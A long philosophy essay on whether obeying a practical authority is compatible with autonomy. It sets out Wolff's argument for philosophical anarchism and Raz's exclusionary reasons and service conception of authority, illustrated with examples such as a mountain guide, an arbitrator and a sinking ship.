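# Can a person obey an authority and remain autonomous? Wolff, Raz and directives from AI

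## What does it mean to defer to a practical authority?

Practical authority is the standing to give other people reasons or duties to act by telling them what to do. Judges, employers, parents and ships' captains all claim some of it, and states claim it over more people and more kinds of conduct. To defer to such an authority is to do as it says because it says so, even when one would have chosen differently. Philosophers of politics and law have long asked what could justify this. Part of the question is whether someone who acts on another's orders can still be autonomous, that is, self-governing. The answer depends heavily on what one means by authority and autonomy, since both words have several meanings that are easily confused.

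### Commands and their neighbours

Suppose a driver has parked in a side street and five people want her to move the car. A man with a crowbar threatens to smash the windscreen unless she moves it. A neighbour advises her to park elsewhere because the elm overhead drops branches in high wind. Another neighbour, who has a delivery van coming, requests that she move. A passer-by argues that the car shouldn't stay there because it is blocking a fire hydrant, which she can see for herself once she looks. Then a police officer commands her to move it. She might drive off in any of the five cases, and an onlooker would see the same action each time, but her reason for going would be different.

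The threat gives her a reason to move by making it dangerous to stay put, and without the crowbar she would no longer have that reason. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, distinguished authority from power by comparing a thief who demands a wallet at gunpoint with a government that sends a tax bill. The thief has power over his victim, but nobody supposes that he has a right to the money. The taxpayer normally pays even when he thinks he could get away with not paying. If he does dodge the bill, he thinks of himself as cheating, and Wolff observes that no one would talk of "cheating" a thief. The legal theorist H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, noticed something similar about the word "command". It fits an army or a body of disciples, where someone holds a settled position above the others, but sounds odd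 when applied to a gunman.

Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, argues that an instruction is authoritative only if it is backed by the threat of a sanction. He also holds that authoritative instructions create obligations. The difficulty about autonomy arises from the obligation, so a driver who had no fear of a fine would face it just as much.

Advice works by changing what the hearer believes. The neighbour who mentions the elm gives the driver reason to think her car is at risk, but if the driver knows that a tree surgeon came last week, she wrongs nobody by leaving the car where it is. A request is closer to a command, because the driver moves her car partly because the neighbour asked. But someone who issues a command claims to have settled the decision, rather than leaving it to the hearer as a request does.

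The argument about the hydrant is perhaps the easiest of these to mistake for a command, since people in authority often explain themselves. Wolff holds that a person who complies because she has come to see that the act is right has not obeyed anyone. The speaker only prompted her to notice her duty, as a friend or her own conscience could have done. So if the police officer mentions the hydrant and the driver moves because of the hydrant, the officer's authority played no part in her decision.

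### Orders and forecasts

A hurricane is approaching, and a forecaster announces that the sea will cover the coast road by midnight. The county then orders everyone who lives below the road to leave. The forecast gives a resident a reason to believe something about the water, while the order is meant as a reason to leave. If the county has the authority it claims, she now has a duty to leave. She may be foolish to ignore the forecast, but that is not disobedience, because the forecaster never told her to do anything. If she stays after the order, she has disobeyed the county, even if the road is dry in the morning.

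The forecaster has theoretical authority, which is expertise that gives other people reasons to believe something without putting them under a duty to act. The county claims practical authority, and its order is a directive, meaning an order, rule or decision meant to bind the people it addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates theoretical authority with a doctor's diagnosis and practical authority with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A legislature that sets such a limit gives drivers a new duty to keep to 55, rather than reporting a discovery about the right speed for the road. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) treat this contrast between action and belief as the best place to begin. On their minimal conception, practical authority is the kind of normative authority that concerns what people do, and any richer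 feature needs a separate argument.

Theoretical and practical authority can belong to different people. A forecaster may know far more about storms than the official who signs the evacuation order, but the forecaster cannot order anybody out of their house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Heidi Hurd as one of those who find the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as theoretical authorities about the duties people have. On that view, an evacuation order is an informed report that residents ought to leave. This would remove most of the problem of obedience, since believing an expert is far less puzzling than obeying one. But it would also make it hard to explain how a legislature could create a duty to drive at 55 when it might just as sensibly have chosen 50.

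### Being obeyed and having a right to be

"Authority" is ambiguous in another way. Wolff points out that saying someone has authority may mean that people accept his claim to be obeyed, or that the claim is true. Philosophers call the first de facto authority and the second legitimate authority. If a man in a reflective jacket directs cars at a junction where the lights have failed, and drivers stop because they take him to be in charge, he has de facto authority there. Whether he has legitimate authority depends on whether he has the right he appears to claim, which wearing the jacket does not give him. Sociologists who follow Max Weber, however, often call an authority "legitimate" when the people under it accept it, which is what philosophers mean by "de facto".

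The impostor at the junction also shows that a good reason to comply is not enough to make an authority legitimate. Everyone else is following his signals, so a driver who ignored them would probably cause a crash. Wolff makes the same point about governments. Even under a very unjust government, people often have good reason to do what the law says, because it forbids something that was wrong anyway or because defiance would do more harm than submission. Neither reason gives the government a right to their obedience.

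Being justified in using force against people doesn't give someone authority over them either. Star and Delmas take an example from Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher who became Wolff's most influential opponent. Someone may be justified in knocking out people who have a dangerous disease and locking them up to protect the public. But he exercises no authority over them, because he has moved their bodies without giving them a duty to do anything.

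Legitimate and de facto authority are still connected in practice, at least in politics. On Raz's account, much of the case for having a government is that it gets large numbers of people to coordinate, and it can't do that if nobody listens. He therefore thinks a political authority will rarely be legitimate unless people also obey it to a fair extent.

### Because someone said so

Obedience, in the sense that matters here, means doing what a person says "because he tells you to do it", as Wolff puts it. Most people who never commit murder are not obeying the law against it, because they would refrain even if no such law existed. A driver who slows to 30 on an icy road without thinking about the speed limit is not obeying it either. In *What Is the Problem with Authority*, Owens defines obedience by its motive, as complying simply because one recognises an obligation that comes from the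 source of the command, whatever other reasons there may be to comply.

An obedient person acts on what philosophers call a content-independent reason. They have this reason because someone told them what to do, and they would have had the same sort of reason if they had been told to do something else. When a police officer waves traffic to the left of an accident, drivers have a reason to go left, and they would have had the same sort of reason to go right if she had waved them that way. Valentini, in *The Content-independence of Political Obligation*, describes the supposed duty to obey the law as a duty to do what the law commands because the law commands it, apart from the merits of the particular act.

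An authority can give content-independent reasons without being entitled to command anything it likes, because its scope can be limited. A manager may be able to settle who works on Saturday, so that an employee who is told to come in should do so even if they think another arrangement would be more efficient. It does not follow that the manager can settle whether the employee does something dangerous or immoral.

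Reasons can be content-independent even where there is no authority. The man with the crowbar could have demanded the driver's phone instead, and she would have had the same kind of reason to hand it over. Similarly, a person who has promised to help a friend on Sunday has a reason to turn up whether the job is painting or moving a piano. A command differs from a threat in that the speaker claims the hearer has a duty, and from a promise in that someone other than the person bound creates the duty. Legislators and officials may not mind why people comply. A tax office wants the right sum, whether the taxpayer sends it out of duty, fear or habit. The philosophical dispute is about whether the demand gives the taxpayer the kind of reason the state says it does, and whether a self-governing person could ever act on such a reason.

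### Three senses of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that Joel Feinberg counted at least four meanings of "autonomy", among them the capacity to govern oneself, actually governing oneself, and a set of rights over one's own life. The argument about authority mainly uses three senses, which do not match Feinberg's one-to-one.

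By autonomy, Wolff means moral autonomy. A morally autonomous person takes full responsibility for her acts by making the final decision about what she ought to do. She may listen to advice, but she judges for herself whether it is good before acting on it.

Rational self-reliance is acting on one's own judgement, all things considered, including one's judgement about whom to follow. A person who is self-reliant in this sense can still hand over many particular decisions, provided she has judged for herself that someone else should make them.

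Raz usually uses "autonomy" to mean personal autonomy, which belongs to a whole life more than to a single decision. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) quotes his description of the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". In Raz's view, a person becomes autonomous in this sense by choosing among worthwhile options.

The same act of deference can affect moral autonomy, rational self-reliance and personal autonomy differently. Suppose a climber joins a party led by a mountain guide, having satisfied herself that the guide reads snow much better than she does. Halfway up, the guide orders everyone down, and she goes without making up her own mind about whether to turn back. She has given up her moral autonomy on that question, because the guide made the final decision. Her rational self-reliance seems intact, since she used her own considered judgement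 in deciding to follow the guide. It is hard to see what personal autonomy she has lost, because climbing is still part of a life she has chosen, whoever decides where the party turns round.

Two people could agree on every fact about this climber and still disagree about whether she is autonomous, and a fair amount of the argument over authority risks being a disagreement of this kind. In a passage quoted in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy*, Raz warns against confusing personal autonomy, an ideal of individual well-being, with moral autonomy, which he traces to Kant's idea that morality consists of principles people enact for themselves. He thought the two were only very indirectly related. An argument that authority leaves one of them unharmed may therefore not apply to the other.

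### The puzzle

Now suppose that the climber disagrees. The sky looks clear to her, the snow feels firm, and she thinks the party should go on, but the guide still orders them down. Had she agreed with the order, it would have been hard to say whether she was obeying it or following her own opinion. When she disagrees, though, deferring has two kinds of downside.

One problem is that obeying an authority seems either pointless or irrational. A rational person, it seems, does what she thinks the balance of reasons supports. If the climber already thinks she should go down, the order adds nothing. If she thinks she should go on, obeying the order means acting against what she thinks she has most reason to do.

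The other worry concerns autonomy. Acting autonomously seems to require acting on one's own judgement, and the guide wants the climber to act on his. This worry can remain after the first is answered. Somebody might prove to her that the guide is nearly always right and that people who overrule him tend to get caught in avalanches. That would be strong evidence that obeying him is sensible, but she could still say that the decision was hers to make and that she had let him make it. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) describes its subject as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another", a phrase that fits both worries.

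Wolff concluded that the conflict between authority and autonomy has no solution, because a person who takes full responsibility for her acts may do what an authority commands, but never because the authority commands it. He therefore accepted a form of philosophical anarchism, the view that no state has a right to be obeyed, even when complying is wise.

Raz replied that it can be rational to follow another's directives when doing so helps one act better on the reasons one already has than judging the matter directly would. According to *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, he accepted the moral importance that Wolff gave to autonomy but denied that authority has to conflict with it.

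## Why did Wolff think that an autonomous person obeys no one?

Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, admits that he set out to show how a state could have legitimate authority over people who kept their moral autonomy. He told a class at Columbia University that he would do this, and so solve what he considered the fundamental problem of political philosophy. Halfway through the semester he had to tell the students that he had failed. He kept searching for some years, and eventually decided that he could find no justification for the state's authority because there wasn't one.

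His argument takes up a single short chapter. He doesn't number the premises, but they amount to this:

1. People who can choose freely and reason about their choices have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for what they do.
2. Taking responsibility for an act means making the final decision oneself about whether one ought to do it.
3. Obeying someone means doing as they say because they say so, and so accepting their decision as final.
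4. If anyone had legitimate authority over a free and rational person, that person would owe them obedience.
5. So nobody has legitimate authority over a free and rational person, who would otherwise owe them something that he or she has an obligation not to give.

Wolff was writing about states, but none of his premises is about states, and he himself concludes that no person has legitimate authority over another. If his argument is sound, it also applies to mountain guides and ships' captains.

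The obligation in the first premise includes finding out the facts, predicting what will happen, and questioning one's own motives and principles. Someone who says she will take the blame without having thought about the matter has acknowledged the obligation but hasn't met it. A person can meet it in full and still do the wrong thing, because the obligation is to try to find out what is right. Children have it only in part, since their ability to reason is still developing.

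Wolff's conclusion needs a further assumption, because genuine obligations can conflict. A woman who has promised to be at a wedding and at a hospital bedside on the same afternoon can't keep both promises, but it doesn't follow that one of them was void. Similarly, a duty to obey might exist alongside a duty to be autonomous, and sometimes outweigh it. Wolff rules this out by calling autonomy the "primary obligation" of human beings. He gives little argument for ranking it so high, and he concedes in his preface that he had "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory".

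The conclusion is less radical in practice than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) treats philosophical anarchism as a theoretical idea, separate from anarchism as political activism, and someone who holds it might never break a law. When Wolff went on holiday to Britain, he obeyed British law out of prudence and because he valued public order. He thinks an anarchist should obey the law at home for similar reasons, and should regard any feeling of special obligation to "my" government as sentiment.

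### Proofs and travellers' reports

Wolff thinks an autonomous person can take advice and still make her own decisions. She can even learn from others what her moral obligations are, but only in the way that one mathematician learns from another. A student who reads Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would probably never have thought of it herself. But once she has followed the steps, she can see that the theorem is true, and it no longer matters who Euclid was. By contrast, when an explorer comes home and describes a lake beyond the mountains, his listeners can't see the lake, so they have to take his word for it.

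On Wolff's view, if a friend tells an autonomous person that eating meat is wrong, she should ask why, and change her diet only if she finds the reasons good. She is bound by moral constraints like anyone else and can't make them up, but she is the only judge of what they are.

The contrast concerns moral obligations, and it is less clear how far Wolff means it to apply to facts. People could decide very little if they had to verify every map and timetable. Yet he says that American citizens have an obligation to learn enough modern science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy. He thinks a citizen who doesn't understand radiation can't have an opinion on whether bomb shelters would work, and so is at the mercy of her representatives. He adds that learning enough is easier than it sounds, because policy seldom depends on technical details.

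### Complying on a sinking ship

Wolff's best-known example shows how an autonomous person can do as she is told. A ship is sinking, the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats, and everyone else is obeying him because he is the captain. One passenger goes where he sends her because she judges that disobedience would cause confusion and lead to deaths. In Wolff's sense she has not obeyed him. She would have done the same, for the same reason, if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had happened to follow them. The captain's rank was not one of her reasons, but his order did affect her decision, because without it she would have had no reason to go to that particular boat.

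Some legal philosophers, following David Enoch, explain directives in general as triggering reasons that people already have. On this account, the passenger already had a reason to do whatever would prevent confusion, and the captain's order triggered that reason by settling what would prevent it. Ehrenberg (2024), in *You Might be an Anarchist if*, argues that anyone who explains law this way is committed to philosophical anarchism, because on their account the law never creates a new reason to act. If he is right, Wolff's reading of the shipwreck is less eccentric than it first appears, and people can reach Wolff's conclusion without sharing his views about autonomy.

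But the example suits Wolff, because the captain is useful only because everybody is following him. If he also knew that the port-side boats were rotten, and ordered everyone to starboard with no time to explain, the passenger would have a reason to listen to him that wouldn't apply to a shouting stranger. Wolff could reply that she is treating the order as evidence about the boats, as people at home treat the explorer's report as evidence about the lake, and that she still decides for herself what to do. That is a reasonable answer, but it allows her to rely on the captain's judgement for the one fact that settles what she should do.

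### Forfeiting autonomy without losing responsibility

Obedience does not make a person any less responsible. For Wolff, people are responsible for their acts because they are capable of choosing, and they can't put that capacity aside. A soldier who fires because an officer told him to has still chosen to fire. Even a slave remains morally responsible for what he does. (Owens, by contrast, thinks that a command can transfer some responsibility to the person who gives it.)

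Autonomy is different because it consists in taking the responsibility one has, which people can fail to do. They forfeit their autonomy when they carry out commands without trying to work out whether what is commanded is good or wise. They can do this briefly or for life, on one subject or on all, and can still refuse certain acts, such as killing, whoever commands them. A person who obeys must therefore still answer for an act that she let someone else decide on.

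### The exception: everyone votes for every law

Wolff thinks that his argument would not apply to one kind of state, a unanimous direct democracy, in which every citizen votes on every proposal and a single vote against defeats it. Each citizen has then personally willed every law in force, so nobody submits to anyone else's will by obeying the law.

This is possible even when people have different interests. Wolff imagines a community whose members disagree sharply about money but vote unanimously for a set of principles on which an arbitration board will settle their disputes. The board then rules against one of them. He would dearly like to ignore the ruling, but he has a duty to comply, "whatever it decides", because the principles that guide the board came from his own will. According to Wolff, the board has authority over him and he is still autonomous.

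One might object that this man is only obeying himself, so no authority is involved. Wolff answers that the law comes from the whole community and has its power behind it, so it is more than a private resolution. By the end of the book he is less sure, and calls the arrangement more a limiting case of a solution than a true example of a legitimate state. It also works only while people agree, but politics exists largely to deal with disagreement.

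A citizen's change of mind creates a further difficulty. Suppose that someone votes for a curfew in March and by June has concluded that curfews are unjust. Wolff compares the laws of such a state to moral principles, which continue to bind the person who adopted them when they become inconvenient. But this citizen now thinks the law is wrong, not just inconvenient, and elsewhere Wolff says that people have a duty "unceasingly to weigh the merits" of what they do. If she ought to act on her June judgement, the law has lost its authority over her. If her March vote still binds her, a person can be autonomous while acting against her current view of the merits, provided that she authorised this earlier.

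Ordinary democracies fall well outside the exception. An elected representative usually has no instructions from his constituents on how to vote, so the laws he passes no more express their will than a kindly dictator's laws would. Majority rule leaves the losing side subject to laws they voted against. Even if everyone agreed at the outset to accept majority decisions, the problem would remain, because they could equally have agreed to obey a new dictator chosen by lot each day.

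### The doctor

Wolff gives an apparent counterexample to his own view. He says that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and so forfeits his autonomy over his health. He thinks this is plainly reasonable, and even wonders whether, in a world full of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to do the same. Yet he also holds that everyone has a continuing obligation to achieve the highest possible degree of autonomy.

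The word "possible" might reconcile these claims. A man with a burst appendix can't go to medical school first, so he breaks no obligation by doing what the surgeon says. But citizens would then have the same excuse. Few of them can judge how much of a pesticide is safe in drinking water, and those who can probably know little about bridge design. If the obligation lapses wherever people can't realistically judge, it gives no reason to deny an authority's legitimacy on those subjects. The argument would then depend on how much people are able to learn, whereas Wolff wanted to show that a legitimate state was as impossible as a round square.

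Wolff might say instead that the patient acts reasonably but still fails to meet a moral obligation. That would preserve the obligation, but it is hard to believe that someone does wrong by taking antibiotics on medical advice.

A better defence is that the doctor has no authority. The patient can walk out without wronging him, because the doctor's prescriptions are expert recommendations and he has no right to compliance. So the example shows that handing over a decision can be sensible, but leaves open whether anyone could have a right to that. But the numbered argument's ground for rejecting authority was that obedience would breach an obligation. If handing over a decision sometimes breaches no obligation, Wolff needs another reason to say that nobody could have a right to obedience in those cases.

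Wolff's final chapter suggests one more reply. There he condemns "willful heteronomy", or deliberate rule by another's will, which he describes as letting someone else determine the principles by which one acts. A patient who wants to get well and lets the doctor choose the drug has kept her own principles and delegated only the means. This explains fairly well why seeing a doctor seems so harmless, but principles and means are not always easy to separate. If one treatment for throat cancer offers a better chance of survival and another is more likely to save the patient's voice, a doctor who picks one without asking her has decided what matters most in her life. And if delegating the means is acceptable, much of what governments do might be acceptable too.

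### Each question, or whom to trust?

According to the second premise, a responsible person makes the final decision herself. This could mean that she must judge every act on its merits before she does it. A weaker reading, rational self-reliance, requires only that her conduct ultimately rest on her own judgement, including her judgement about whom to follow. Wolff's argument needs the first reading, because a climber could satisfy the second by choosing a good guide and then doing as the guide says. Raz uses this distinction in his answer to Wolff.

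The stricter reading is harder to defend. Presumably people should think about what they do because it matters that they get it right. If so, a climber who knows that her guide judges snow much better than she does has a reason to leave that judgment to him. Wolff himself says that the duty of autonomy "dictates only that I use all available information". He is explaining why a man who is lost in a forest, with no idea which way to go, gives up no autonomy by picking a direction at random. But the guide's record is available information too, and a climber who overrules him has to disregard it.

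Wolff comes close to granting something similar when he discusses Rousseau, who argued that an outvoted citizen remains free because the vote shows him that he was wrong about the general good. Wolff illustrates the idea with a hospital intern who mistakes appendicitis for poisoning and orders a stomach pump, which would kill the patient. Wolff accepts that a senior doctor who cancels the order helps the intern do what he really wanted, which was to cure the patient. He objects to Rousseau's argument because majorities are often mistaken, but he grants that if they never were, the outvoted citizen would get what he willed by losing the vote.

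Wolff can still deny that the example generalizes. The intern and the senior doctor have the same goal, there is a fact about what will achieve it, and the intern cares about the stomach pump only as a means. Political disputes are often about the goals themselves, which superior knowledge doesn't settle as easily.

Wolff could also argue that the climber faces a dilemma. If she reserves the right to decide each time whether to follow the guide, she denies his authority and merely finds his orders useful, but if she gives up that right, she is no longer the one who decides. This is probably his best reply, but it leaves out a common kind of trust. The climber can follow orders without assessing each one, while watching for signs that her trust is misplaced, such as whisky on the guide's breath or an order to abandon an injured member of the party. She then neither decides every question on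 its merits nor obeys mindlessly. Wolff would call this a partial forfeiture of autonomy, as he does when someone submits to every command except a command to kill. But to show that this forfeiture is wrong, he would have to explain why the doctor's patient may do much the same thing.

### Promising to obey

Wolff accepts that promises are binding. He even accepts that if the members of a society have all promised to obey a government, it has a right to command them, so any state founded on such a promise is legitimate. But he objects that people who make this promise forfeit their autonomy, and he calls the result "voluntary slavery".

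So the fifth step, as stated, claims more than Wolff himself believes. He thinks legitimate authority is possible, but that no one can be subject to it and remain autonomous (apart from his one exception). He then says that giving up the commitment to autonomy is out of the question. But if it is wrong to promise obedience, why should the promise bind? Most people think that a promise to rob a bank creates no duty to rob it. Wolff could answer that some promises bind even though it was wrong to make them. A landlord who promises the same flat to two families has behaved badly, but still owes something to both. Applied to obedience, though, this answer implies that a duty to obey, once created, can prevail over the duty to be autonomous, which undermines the high ranking of autonomy that the argument relied on.

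Promises and commands both give content-independent reasons, so Wolff needs to explain why a promise can bind a person if a command can't. He would answer that someone who promises to help a friend paint has decided for herself what she will do, only earlier, whereas someone who promises to obey has left that decision to another person.

That seems right about many promises of obedience, but it is hard to reconcile with the arbitration board. The man who loses his case there is bound by a decision whose content he didn't know when he voted, and Wolff says that he keeps his autonomy because he willed the principles behind it. A climber who wants to turn back whenever the avalanche risk is high, and who appoints a guide to judge when it is, seems to be in the same position. Wolff might accept this and point out that hardly any citizen has adopted the principles of the state she lives under.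 That would be a serious objection to existing states, but it wouldn't show that obedience as such is incompatible with autonomy.

### Does the argument also forbid believing people?

People are responsible for what they believe as well as for what they do. If responsibility rules out acting because someone said so, it might also rule out believing something because someone said so. Benjamin McMyler examines this parallel in *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014). By theoretical authority he means an authority over belief that closely resembles a commander's authority over action, which is stronger than a weather forecaster's expertise. He thinks most epistemologists tacitly assume that no such authority exists, so their position on belief is much like the anarchist's position on action. McMyler argues that unless someone can find a relevant difference between the two cases, we must accept both kinds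 of anarchism or reject both.

Anarchism about belief would still allow people to consider what experts say. A juror could treat a witness's statement as one piece of evidence and weigh it for herself, just as the passenger on the sinking ship takes account of the captain's orders, but she could not simply take the witness's word. People who regard all testimony as evidence may find Wolff's view of commands more natural as a result. But anyone who thinks that people often take a friend's word without abandoning their responsibilities as thinkers has some reason to doubt that obeying is always an abdication.

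Wolff has a candidate for the relevant difference, since his contrast between the mathematician and the explorer applies only to learning about moral obligations. Several recent philosophers agree with him that morality is special in this respect. Alison Hills, for instance, describes a woman called Eleanor who is thinking about becoming a vegetarian. A friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she simply believes it. Her belief may be true, but she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she may not know what to think when a slightly different case comes up.

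*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, an essay for the philosophy journal *Ergo*, traces both this suspicion of moral advice and Wolff's suspicion of commands to the worry that people who defer escape responsibility for what they think and do. Its solution comes from "Authority in Morals", a lecture by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared conscience to memory. Everyone has to rely on their own memory to think about the past, but it is foolish to treat it as the last word. A professor who wants to know whether she attended every faculty meeting last year should check the minutes. She still uses her own memory to find them, because she has to recall that someone took notes. Similarly, a person who asks for moral guidance still has to judge whom to ask.

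An obedient person also has to interpret an order and apply it to her own situation before she can carry it out. As Anscombe puts it, "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". The essay reads this remark in two ways. It may mean that obedience without responsibility is impossible, because to obey is to act intentionally, knowing what one is doing. Or it may mean that such obedience is possible but defective, and that no authority could have a right to it. On either reading, the important question is whether a person defers well or badly. A student who has followed the arguments about vegetarianism, can't tell which side is right and adopts his professor's view may be deferring well. A classmate who skipped the reading and adopts the professor's view out of laziness is deferring badly.

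Showing that people who obey can't lose their responsibility doesn't answer Wolff, who said that even slaves remain responsible. He objects that people who obey fail to take that responsibility. The point about deferring well or badly is more damaging to his argument, because it suggests that someone can take responsibility by choosing carefully whom to follow and when.

Wolff's best response is to ask what happens when the careful subject thinks an order is mistaken. According to *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a command to obey without thinking has no force, so whoever refuses it does nothing wrong. That protects her against authorities who demand too much. But she might also think about an order that is within the authority's limits and still disagree with it. If she may refuse whenever she disagrees, Wolff will say that she was never under authority. If she must comply, he will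 say that somebody else made the final decision, however much thought she gave it first.

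## How can obedience be rational on Raz's account?

Joseph Raz thought that a careful subject could disagree with an order, obey it, and still be acting as reason requires. He held that people sometimes have good reason not to act on their own view of the merits of a case. Doing one thing while believing that the merits favour another is therefore not always irrational, even if it seems so.

Raz (1939–2022) spent most of his life studying how laws and other norms give people reasons. Finnis, in *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy, considers him the outstanding investigator of that subject for half a century. An early book, *Practical Reason and Norms*, described the special kind of reason his defence of obedience depends on. The essay "Legitimate Authority" (1979) used it to answer the charge that obeying is irrational. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) set out the service conception,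 his theory that authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects act on the reasons that already apply to them. Raz modified and defended the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

### Reasons not to act on reasons

Most reasons count directly for or against doing something. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and having to carry it all day is a reason to leave it at home. Raz calls these first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some other reason.

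In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz imagines that Ann hears late one evening about a complicated investment, with an offer that expires at midnight. She could read through the papers, but after an exhausting day she doesn't trust herself to judge them properly, so she turns the offer down without claiming that the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on whatever she might conclude that night about the price and the risks, whereas a high price would be a reason against buying.

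Ann's tiredness gives her what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If a bank had offered her a much better investment, that would have been a strong reason to turn this one down, but a high enough return on this one could have outweighed it. Her tiredness isn't weighed against the return, because however good the figures look to her at eleven at night, she has the same grounds for distrusting her reading of them.

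Raz therefore rejects the claim that a rational person always acts on the balance of first-order reasons, since Ann can suspect that those reasons favour buying and still be rational in refusing. He can accept that a rational person always acts on the balance of all her reasons, including reasons about which reasons to act on. Both balances usually favour the same action, which is perhaps why it sounds obvious that a rational person always acts on "the balance of reasons".

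An exclusionary reason limits which reasons people act on, but they can still think about any reason they like. Ann may go over the figures, and someone under orders may firmly believe that the orders are foolish. People can also still act on reasons that favour what they were told to do, which Raz made clear in 2006, as Kirby (2017) notes in *The Service Conception*. When a warden orders a skater off a frozen lake, the skater may leave partly because she can hear the ice cracking.

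### What an order adds

Another of Raz's characters, a soldier called Jeremy, receives an order to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives him strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits the friend may well be right about them, but he doesn't think this settles whether he should obey, because he believes a soldier should obey even mistaken orders.

If Jeremy's officer has the authority he claims, the order gives Jeremy a first-order reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason not to act on at least some of the considerations against taking it. Raz calls this combination a protected reason, because the exclusionary reason protects the first-order one from competing reasons. On Kirby's reading, this is also what Raz means by a duty, and it explains why people think of duties as non-optional even when they have many reasons to do something else.

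An order differs from a request because it gives an exclusionary reason. If a neighbour asks a driver to move her car, she may weigh the request against the trouble of finding another space, but an order from a police officer with authority also gives her a reason not to let that trouble decide the matter.

This describes how someone thinks when she treats an order as binding. Jeremy may be wrong to think that way, since his officer may have no right to requisition anything. Wolff could accept all of this and still insist that no order ever really gives anyone a protected reason.

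### The arbitrator

*The Morality of Freedom* begins its argument with two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose a builder has replaced a roof and billed the homeowner £8,000. The homeowner won't pay because the roof leaks. The arbitrator reads the contract, inspects the roof, deducts £3,000 for the leak and orders the homeowner to pay £5,000.

The ruling gives the owner a content-independent reason to pay £5,000, but the arbitrator was supposed to base that figure on the contract, the work and the leak, which already bore on what the owner should pay before the arbitration. Raz generalises this in the dependence thesis, which Kirby quotes from the 1986 book: directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects".

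These reasons needn't concern the subject's own interests. The owner would be better off paying nothing, yet she has reason to pay a fair price for the work. Raz makes the same point about soldiers. Their commanders should give orders that serve the defence of the country, even when those orders seriously harm the soldiers' interests. The orders can still satisfy the dependence thesis, because the soldiers themselves have reason to defend their country.

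The thesis is about how authorities should decide, and an authority can decide properly and still get the answer wrong. Perhaps a better arbitrator would have taken off £3,500. The owner must still pay £5,000, because a ruling that bound only those who agreed with it would not settle the dispute. Raz does allow the parties to disregard the ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe or heard the case drunk, or if important new evidence turns up.

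Suppose the owner treats the arbitrator's ruling as one consideration among others. She starts from his figure of £5,000, remembers the leak, and takes off £3,000 for it. She would then pay £2,000, but the arbitrator had already taken the leak into account, so it would have reduced the bill twice. She can rely on his ruling or on the reasons behind it, but she can't count both.

Raz concludes from this that a legitimate directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons instead of being added to them, which he calls the pre-emption thesis. The ruling replaces only the reasons that the arbitrator had the job of assessing. If the owner's child falls ill on the day the money is due and she has to drive to the hospital instead of the bank, she can still count the illness as a reason, though not the leak, because the arbitrator was deciding how much she owed, not what she should do in an emergency.

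The point about double counting doesn't quite establish the thesis by itself. The owner would also avoid counting the leak twice if she tore up the ruling and worked out the price herself. To show that she should keep the ruling and set aside the reasons behind it, Raz has to show that she will do better that way. (Some critics think that even then she should give the ruling extra weight instead of letting it replace anything.)

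### When does a directive bind?

In the 2006 version of Raz's account, an authority is legitimate over a person on some matter when two conditions hold. The normal justification thesis requires that she would conform better to the reasons that apply to her apart from the authority's directives if she intended to be guided by those directives. The independence condition requires that, on that matter, it is better for her to conform to reason than to decide for herself, unaided by authority. Kirby counts the dependence thesis as a further condition, so an official who issued sensible orders by drawing lots would not have authority.

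Raz, as Kirby explains, distinguishes conforming to a reason from complying with it. A person conforms to a reason by doing what it supports, whatever her motive, and complies with it only if she also acts for that reason. Suppose a warden puts up a sign closing a path because the cliff beneath it is crumbling, and a walker who knows nothing about the cliff turns back because of the sign. She has conformed to her reason to avoid the edge without complying with it. Raz requires only conformity, because if people had to act on the underlying reasons themselves, no directive could ever take the place of those reasons.

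On Raz's account, the reasons that apply to the walker also don't depend on what she believes. He is a realist about reasons, which means he thinks there are facts about what reasons a person has, and she can be mistaken about them. The walker had a reason to stay off the path before anyone told her about the cliff, and she would have had it even if she had been certain the path was safe. So a person who believes she would do better on her own can still be bound by an authority's orders if she would in fact do worse.

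Raz's account compares following an authority over many decisions with relying on one's own judgment over the same decisions. Suppose the mountain guide would get 95 out of a hundred decisions about turning back right, and the climber would get 80 right. By following him throughout, she can expect five mistakes instead of twenty. Today's order may be one of the five, but if she can't tell which orders are mistaken, she does better to follow him, and on Raz's view even a mistaken order can bind her.

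The test is how well she would act on her reasons overall, and some reasons matter far more than others, so the seriousness of mistakes counts as well as their number. If each of the guide's five errors would bury the party in an avalanche and each of her twenty would spoil an afternoon, she would conform better to reason by ignoring him.

### Why obeying might improve what people do

The most obvious way for an authority to satisfy the normal justification thesis is to know more than the people it directs. A guide can judge snow conditions, and a food safety agency can test for bacteria that shoppers can't see.

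Someone may also have better judgement without having better information. The owner knows at least as much about the roof as the arbitrator does, and the builder surely knows more. But each stands to gain from one answer, and people in that position tend to find their own arguments convincing. A merely competent arbitrator might come closer to a fair price than either because he doesn't care who wins.

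Other people judge correctly what they should do and still don't do it. A runner with a damaged tendon may understand that she needs six weeks of rest, yet go running after three because she feels fine. If she treats her coach's decision about when she may run again as final, she is more likely to do what she herself thinks best. This works even if the coach knows no more than she does, as long as he has a steadier will.

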